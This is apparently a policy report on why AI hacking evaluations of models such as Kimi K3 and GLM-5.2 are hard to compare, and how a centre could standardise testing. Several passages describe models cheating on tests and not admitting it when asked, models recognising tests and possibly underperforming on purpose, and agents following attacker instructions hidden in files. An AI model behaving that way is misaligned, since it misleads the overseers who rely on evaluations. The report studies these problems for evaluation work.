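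The testers disclosed that they switched off the American models' filters, which are on in the public versions. They also ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Its overall hacking score therefore came from ExploitBench alone, while every other model's score drew on more tasks from more areas of hacking. The testers gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, which accounts for the small number of tasks but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the kinds of hacking that ExploitBench leaves out.

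Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment doesn't name the leading American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given Claude Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, the highest score in its report on GLM-5.2. An outsider can't tell how much of the rise from 57.2% to 76.2% came from newer models and how much from changes in the test.

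TechInformed notes that later steps in the network test take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half of the work, probably much less. Even so, Kimi K3 was far behind on both tests, and none of these problems seems large enough to explain a 44-point gap.

### What one success in ten attempts means

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in 10% of its attempts, but ten attempts are too few to pin down its true success rate. A common way to find the range of plausible rates is the 95% Wilson interval:

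(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate (0.1), n is the number of attempts (10), and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. This gives (0.292 ± 0.267) ÷ 1.384, or about 2% to 40%. The interval for the closed model that succeeded six times is 31% to 83%, so the two overlap. The average number of steps, 17 against 28.5, is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because it also reflects what happened in the failed attempts.

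The number of attempts a model gets at each task also changes its reported score. Testers often report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task would score 10% at pass@1 and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) at pass@10. Kimi K3's success rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, so its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from about 17% to 99%.

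Suppose the model's true success rate is 10%, and two laboratories each run ten attempts on the same network. Each has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The chance that one laboratory sees at least one success and the other sees none is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 45%. The first could then truthfully report that the model can take over a small company network by itself, and the second that it failed every time.

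A score of zero leaves some uncertainty too. If Kimi K3 had a 7% chance of fully exploiting each V8 flaw, it would still fail on all 41 about 5% of the time (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05), so 7% is a reasonable upper bound. But this calculation assumes the tasks are independent. Because all 41 flaws are in the same program, a model that lacks one skill needed to attack V8 may fail on every task. If the 41 tasks provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper bound rises to about 26%. Both bounds apply only to flaws in V8.

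### Different risks and different tasks

Developers choose which dangers to test for, and many results don't exist. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no scores of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, or safeguards. Moonshot's technical announcement of Kimi K3 covered benchmarks at length but included almost nothing about risks, and Mowshowitz found no standard testing of open models for biological dangers. An official comparing the two companies' models on biology would have to run new tests.

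Even when two testers cover the same risk, their tasks may differ greatly in difficulty. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both require models to turn software flaws into working attacks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, CAISI reports scores of 57% and 41% for the same models. Comparing Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score with GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score would make Mythos Preview seem more than four times as good, but on either test alone its score is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high.

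The choice of tasks can also change how far apart two models seem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 41% and 38% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 leads by 22 points on CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 hard problems from a hacking course. GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by more on AISI's simulated network than on AISI's short tasks.

Good testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. AISI tested Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new networks with stronger defences. The new results are more realistic, but readers can't compare them with Kimi K3's 17 steps to see how much Moonshot improved the model in three months.

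### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

Small changes in the instructions can change a score. Z.ai supplies a prompt for mathematics questions that tells GLM-5.2 how to set out its answer, and CAISI's scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also tends to report lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the prompt, in the software that lets a model use tools, and in how much text the model may process.

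Results can even differ within one institute. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench on 8 July, and the joint assessment scored it at 24.4% on 23 July. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, which is more than three times the standard error of the earlier score. The three-point difference matters because Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by only eight points.

The computing budget has a much larger effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a hacking task by the hours a skilled person would need, and reports the longest task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a laboratory that set the limit at 20 million would have reported that every model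 failed.

A low limit also hides progress, because newer models make better use of extra computing. AISI found that the length of tasks the best models could complete grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. But a low limit doesn't distort every comparison. When AISI repeated its July study of open models with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

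Testers also differ on how many answers a model may give. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. The results show what a persistent attacker might achieve if they can check answers freely, but they shouldn't be compared with scores from tests that accept only the first answer.

Giving every model the same token or spending limit doesn't necessarily treat them equally. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete one set of general tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A token limit could therefore cut Kimi K3 off earlier in the tests than other models, while a spending limit would favour models with low prices, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

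The institutes measure budgets in different units. For its network, AISI counts all tokens. For CTF-Archive, CAISI uses weighted tokens, which count everything a model writes but only a fraction of what it reads. For ExploitBench, CAISI allows 300 messages of any length per task.

### Safeguards, versions and hosts

The American models' scores in the Kimi K3 assessment measure what those models can do with their filters off, not what a criminal could get from an ordinary account. If the filters stop most attempts to build an attack, Kimi K3 may even outperform the public versions of those models.

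Models can still refuse some requests with their filters switched off, because they are trained to. CAISI left this training in place in the American models for its GLM-5.2 report. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR (2026) two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final model and a "railfree" one. AISI has also given models open internet access during hacking tests, to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. A developer that tests the public service in a sealed environment with its filters on will get different results for a model with the same name.

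Testers of an open model must also choose how to host it, because anyone can run a copy. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16, since Z.ai seems to serve its customers that way. This saves memory but can make a model slightly worse, though CAISI's comparison with Z.ai's scores suggested that little was lost. Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3 and could run three sets of tasks on it, while the government testers had to leave out some of theirs. The different hosts may explain part of the contrast between the two reports, but the different tasks probably explain more. Kimi K3 had no confirmed success on Irregular's hardest set either, which involves finding new flaws in real software.

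### Deciding what counts as success

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench because its attacks often partly succeeded. If the testers had counted only attacks that let the attacker run any code they chose, the same attempts would have scored 0%. Both figures are accurate, but the first is better for tracking progress, while the second comes closer to measuring whether the model could help a criminal take control of a computer.

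Graders also must decide what to do when a model cheats, for instance by finding the hidden answer instead of solving the task. When METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. The measured length depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating.

| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated length of task |
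|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. But a developer that never looked for cheating would have published the last one, which is 24 times the first, without knowing that anything was wrong. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and that asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal it. AISI's staff read the test records before publishing scores, but a company close to a release may not want to take the time.

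Comparisons with people are no more reliable. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. If an expert who knew similar networks could finish it in 10, a model that completed it would have done the equivalent of 10 hours of human work, half of what AISI's estimate implies. AISI calls human time an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

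A model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. The flaws in ExploitBench date from after 2023, but Kimi K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, so it could include discussions of some of them. This would inflate Kimi K3's score, and possibly the American models' scores as well.

Private tests reduce the problem of leaked questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 19 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern. Leaked questions could explain the wider gap, but PortBench also tests a different skill, translating programs from one programming language to another, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at it.

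Models can also notice that someone is testing them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was in. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed-off test system had worked out the institute's name, despite steps to prevent this. A model that recognises a test might refuse requests that it would accept from a real user, or do badly on purpose to seem less dangerous. Two models with the same refusal rate could then behave quite differently in real use. An open model gives testers one advantage, because they can study its weights for signs that it has recognised a test.

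### Thresholds for concern

Two developers might draw opposite conclusions from identical scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model's hacking risk as "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models, whereas OpenAI's "High" rating in biology doesn't depend on what other models can do. Under a rule like Beam's, every step in a long series of small increases in risk could count as "Limited". NTIA recognised this problem with marginal risk.

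*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety rules of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 34% overall, and all of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, so an outsider can't tell how one company's "acceptable" risk compares with another's. Several companies also judged their risk relative to competitors. The study covers only what companies promise, so some may be more careful in practice.

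### Placing models and tasks on one scale

Statistics can correct for some of these differences. CAISI's method of giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty is a simple form of item response theory. A fuller version adds a third term, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, P is the chance of success and θ is the model's ability. The task's difficulty is b, which CAISI writes as δ. The new term, a, is called discrimination and sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a model's ability is one point above a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 62% when a is 0.5 and 88% when a is 2.

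Suppose one laboratory gives model A tasks of difficulty 0, and it solves 73% of them. Another gives model B tasks of difficulty 2, and it solves 50%. Model A has the higher score, but if a = 1, the formula gives model A an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 2. Model B should therefore solve 88% of the easier tasks. The laboratories need some tasks or models in common to know that the second set is harder. Otherwise, the results are equally consistent with model A being better.

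UK AISI and CAISI calculated the overall hacking scores in the Kimi K3 assessment with an approach "inspired by" this theory. In CAISI's simpler version, a is the same for every task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. Its drawback is that a task with confusing instructions, which good and bad models fail about equally often, counts as much as one that clearly distinguishes them.

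The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, so a better model should have a better chance on every task. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. Some of this is probably luck, but models also have particular strengths and weaknesses. This is a serious problem for Kimi K3's overall score, which estimates its general hacking skill from its skill at attacking V8 and excludes even its successful attack on the simulated network.

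Testers can also use the formula to estimate results they never collected. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and used the model's estimated ability to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set. CAISI marks the figure as an estimate, but anyone who copies it into another table may leave out that label.

The overall result depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, giving equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and hacking. That same month, Epoch AI published an estimated lag of four months, based on a different index. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but an official estimating how long clinics had to prepare could have cited either.

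Item response theory can adjust for differences in task difficulty, but it can't adjust for test conditions that nobody varied. If every American model in the data had its filters off, the method can't estimate how they would have scored with the filters on.

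## How a centre could bring evaluation methods under common standards

A national centre could standardise the vocabulary of model evaluation, the records testers keep, the test procedures, and the thresholds at which a result triggers action. Each of these is harder to agree on than the one before. Two governments can translate each other's terms without changing any decision, but a shared threshold would commit both to treating the same risk as unacceptable.

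| What to unify | Example | Agreement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and risk categories | Whether "safety" includes protection against hackers | Several lists, which experts could map onto one another |
| Record of test conditions | Which prompt and token limit the testers used | Detailed guidance, mostly voluntary |
| Test procedures | How many attempts a model gets, and who grades them | Partial for simple question sets, little for AI agents |
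| Thresholds for action | How well a model must hack before officials warn clinics | Almost none |

### Vocabulary and records

The vocabulary is unsettled, so an "AI safety test" can cover different things in Japan and Britain. Japan's official guide treats security as part of safety. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書* (2026), a report by a task force that included Microsoft, NTT and Fujitsu, notes that in practice companies often discuss and test the two separately, which some members thought was clearer. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and stopped covering bias and free speech.

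Lists of risks also differ. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry non-profit MLCommons, tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, from indiscriminate weapons to defamation (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). In China, a research centre led by the industry ministry is recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark that will cover 31 risks in five categories, according to the South China Morning Post.

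A national centre could publish a table showing which of the 31 Chinese risks fall under each AILuminate category and which have no counterpart, without having to choose between such lists. The Japanese companies asked for a similar guide to how domestic and foreign frameworks correspond. International standards help a little. ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI terms, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series adapts ordinary software testing to AI, but both are too general to specify which hacking tasks to use or what score is too high.

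A common record of test conditions is the easiest useful step. In January 2026 the US centre released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and says that consistent ones are "only beginning to emerge". NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version of the guide.

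In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, built on the draft. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers record the model's version, who hosted it, the prompts and settings, the exact version of the test code, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends keeping complete logs of what the model did and how the grader judged it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be reproducible, which is hardly possible without such records.

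The main obstacle is cost. The Japanese companies complained that storing and reviewing all this evidence is expensive, and wanted a distinction between necessary and desirable evidence. A centre could make a one-page record compulsory and ask for full logs only when two results conflict. Readers could see from the record that tests differ, though it wouldn't make those tests comparable.

### What joint tests have taught

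The network has tried out common procedures in three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems, reading questions and general knowledge in 14 languages. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, knew that two of the tests were probably too easy, but it wanted to learn how to work together. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

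Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, on testing in different languages, which is described in the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

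For the part on fraud and leaks, testers gave a large closed model and a smaller open one 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid an attacker's instructions in a file, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Two other models, and then people, judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one case, an agent began a malicious task, then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges counted it as a pass.

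The human annotators didn't always agree with each other. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. In doubtful cases, some annotators chose pass or fail anyway, while others marked the case as impossible to assess. A common test set is of limited use unless graders agree beforehand on how to handle such cases.

For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks. They agreed to start with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools, then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made little difference. Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In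 one task, the models were told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models might have worked around most of the faults, but a laboratory that had fixed them would have reported higher scores for the same models.

In the statistical analysis by Seah and colleagues, randomness in the output, known as temperature, hurt Model E but not Model F, yet their list of key findings reverses the two models. Readers can catch the mistake only because the team published the details.

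### How much of the procedure to fix

Common procedures are nearly ready for simple question sets but do not yet cover the hardest tests. The network's 2026 guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents and how much a model helps its user, which matter most for an open model. The US centre's November draft begins to address the last of these, how to measure the help a model gives.

The network's most useful distinction is between producing answers and grading them. Every model should always be graded the same way. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits GLM-5.3 may work poorly for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A centre could keep the comparison fair by giving testers the same number of working days to adapt the prompt for each model.

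Testers should adapt the prompt on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final test. That works for thousands of exam questions, but ExploitBench has only 41 software flaws, so the final test would use only 8 to 12. The network acknowledges that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. To test for dangerous abilities, a centre would often have to commission new practice tasks and keep the whole original set for the final test.

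China has gone further in setting numerical requirements. GB/T 45288.2-2025, a voluntary national standard that took effect in February 2025, requires at least 200 test items for each ability and results averaged over three runs. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025). The standard mainly covers useful abilities, such as translating, writing code or recognising objects in pictures.

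A minimum of 200 items is sensible but doesn't allow fine distinctions. For a model that gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points either way. Running the test three times reduces the luck of a single run but not the luck of which questions the testers chose. NIST has worked on this problem in another document in its series, AI 800-3, which uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a NIST statistical method can often estimate the uncertainty more precisely.

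Thresholds are much further from agreement. Japan's institute publishes a free evaluation tool with 258 automatically graded questions and a 92-item checklist for staff. The tool scores a system on ten aspects of safety but has no pass mark, because a medical chatbot and a shopping assistant need different levels of safety. Its main use is to compare the same system before and after a change. Some companies on the task force wanted a fixed standard to show customers and their own managers. The task force left this for the medium or long term, since somebody would have to justify the threshold and win public agreement to it.

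Ghosh and colleagues grade chatbots on how well they resist harmful requests, using a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", but an open model could lose an "Excellent" after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Countries also have good reasons to set different thresholds for the same ability. If clinics in one country install security fixes within two days and clinics in another take a month, the same hacking model is more dangerous in the second country.

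A centre could standardise how governments write their thresholds. Each threshold would specify a test and its version, a score, a margin of error and an action. For example, a health ministry might promise to warn hospitals within 48 hours if an open model completes a given network attack in more than 20% of attempts. Another country could set its threshold at 5% and use the same test results.

### One invented model, from launch to revision

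Laboratories that analyse drinking water check their work by testing identical samples and comparing results. A centre could run the same kind of comparison with an open-weight model as the sample. It would choose a model that is already public, keep a copy, and publish the file's hash so that every laboratory could confirm it had the same weights. A closed model would be a poor choice because its developer can change or withdraw it.

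Suppose five laboratories run this reference model on 200 hacking tasks. Four report success rates of 38%, 40%, 41% and 43%, and the fifth reports 53%. According to its records, the fifth laboratory allowed five times as many tokens as the others. It repeats the test with the agreed limit and gets 43%. The five results now have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, a rough measure of how much a score depends on who ran the test. Scores from two laboratories testing the same model should usually differ by no more than about 6 points (2 × √2 × 2.1).

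A company then launches an open model called Heron as a paid service and promises to publish the weights 11 days later. The centre assigns it to the laboratories that scored the reference model at 40% and 43%. The company can see every question sent to the service, so the laboratories use a small set of tasks that the centre will retire afterwards. The company does not share the weights early, so the laboratories have to wait for publication before they can run the full hidden set on their own machines without revealing it.

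With the weights, the laboratories get 47% and 50% for Heron. The raw scores differ by 3 points, but both laboratories find Heron 7 points better than the reference model. Comparing each laboratory's results with its own earlier ones cancels out habits that affect both models equally. It can't correct for a prompt that happens to suit only Heron, which is one reason to publish a record like this with the score:

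| Item | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Model | Published weights, with hash and download date |
| Host | The laboratory's own machines, 8 bits per weight |
| Safeguards | Removed by fine-tuning, as for the reference model |
| Prompt and tools | Command line and Python; two working days of adaptation on practice tasks |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts per task |
| Test | Hidden set 4, with 200 tasks; method version 2.1 |
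| Grading | Average success rate across attempts; partial progress reported separately |
| Checks | Staff read 100 logs and counted three attempts to cheat as failures |

Every six months the centre replaces the 50 oldest hidden tasks. The other 150 stay, so the centre can compare scores on the old and new sets. After two years none of the original tasks remain. Before using new tasks, the laboratories try them on the reference model. If it solves 60% of them, compared with 41% of the old ones, the new tasks are easier and the centre adjusts for that. The reference model can also help reveal leaked questions. If it scores about the same on a public set and the hidden set, but Heron scores 70% on the public one and about 48% on the hidden one, Heron's developer probably trained it on the public questions.

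Parts of a common system already exist. AILuminate has one set of prompts for practice and another that is kept hidden. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which was due to begin testing in summer 2026, keeps its test data sealed off, scores every model the same way and publishes the results. It is an example of how to run hidden tests, but it does not yet test safety, because its first tasks concern quantum devices, genomics and video.

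Methods have to change too, and each change needs a date. When the centre raises the token limit, the laboratories run Heron and the reference model under both the old and new rules. Heron's score might rise from 48.5% to 61% without any change to the model. The centre would publish both figures so that nobody reports the difference as progress.

### Objections to common standards

The best objection to a common standard is that it can lock in a bad method. In the third joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and the benefit of more tokens faded before 1 million. A committee could reasonably have made 2.5 million the standard, but UK AISI's tests with higher limits showed that this would have hidden much of what newer models can do. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might need a higher limit, and advised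 testers to check the limit before each evaluation.

What to measure is also unsettled. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should aim to measure reliability as well as accuracy. Japan's task force warned that uniform standards could make evaluation less effective. These concerns support giving every procedure an expiry date and letting laboratories run extra tests of their own, but they do little to justify delaying a common record, which would show when a method had stopped working.

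Developers may also train their models to pass. Hidden questions prevent memorisation, but a company that knows the general style of the test can still teach its model to refuse anything similar. The danger is smaller for open models if testers remove the refusals first, as they did with Heron. Testers also drift towards whatever a computer can grade. In biology, multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, while finding out whether a novice could follow a model's advice in a laboratory takes months. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this drift and wants people to check a sample of automatic grades.

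Comparing laboratories on the same dangerous test makes the test harder to keep secret, because each laboratory that receives it could leak it. If each has a 2% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five laboratories (1 − 0.98⁵) and 33% with twenty. For biological weapons, a centre should probably share the real test with only two or three laboratories that have security clearance. The others could compare their methods on harmless tasks that need similar skills. This would provide weaker evidence but still reveal a laboratory with faulty grading or equipment.

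Countries also disagree about what counts as harm. Under China's standard, people rate a model's answers on eight qualities. One of these, harmfulness, covers bias, violence, illegal content and anything contrary to "socialist core values". The US centre has examined Chinese models for censorship, so a frank answer about Chinese politics could improve a model's rating there while lowering it under China's standard. Japanese companies want test questions that reflect Japanese public morals and the user's age.

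Translation doesn't solve this. In the joint exercise, both models handled innocent tasks more safely in Farsi than in English, even when an attacker had hidden instructions in the tasks. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

A centre can avoid much of the disagreement by separating technical questions from political ones. American and Chinese testers can agree on whether attack code runs, even if they never agree on which political answers are harmful. Tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons would form an international core, and each country could add its own tests and report those results separately. A single overall grade would mix core and national results and make the core results harder to trust.

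### Checking results across borders

China, whose companies make the most capable open-weight models, is not a member of the network. Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open models are an unusually good subject for cooperation between the two countries. The 2024 Beijing workshop had already noted that rivals can study the same public files. Loke and Casper add that each country could use these files to check for itself whether the other's models meet a standard.

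One proposal is to start with a technical working group of American and Chinese experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. If that went well, the group could develop common standards for high-risk open models and help clear up misunderstandings. Later it might discuss limits on the dangerous abilities of both open and closed models. After a summit in Beijing, both governments signalled interest in talks on AI. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools was on the agenda, though neither government had confirmed this.

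Loke and Casper are right about checking test results. If the US centre reports that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks, a laboratory in Shanghai can repeat the test, provided the centre shares its tasks and a record of the test conditions. Each side could seal its result before seeing the other's. If the results differed by more than is usual between laboratories, the two sides would have reason to compare logs.

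This kind of checking has to wait until the weights are public. Neither government is likely to share its secret tests, so they would have to start with public or jointly written ones. Loke and Casper also worry that either side might use safety standards against the other, for instance to keep out its products. Repeatable tests would make false accusations easier to expose, but they can't stop a government from testing only its rival's models.

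The idea of common evidence has some support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Most of the 24 countries it assesses are better prepared in their institutions than in their ability to test models. For many of them, a shared reference model and a free set of practice tasks would at first be more useful than taking part in negotiations over thresholds.
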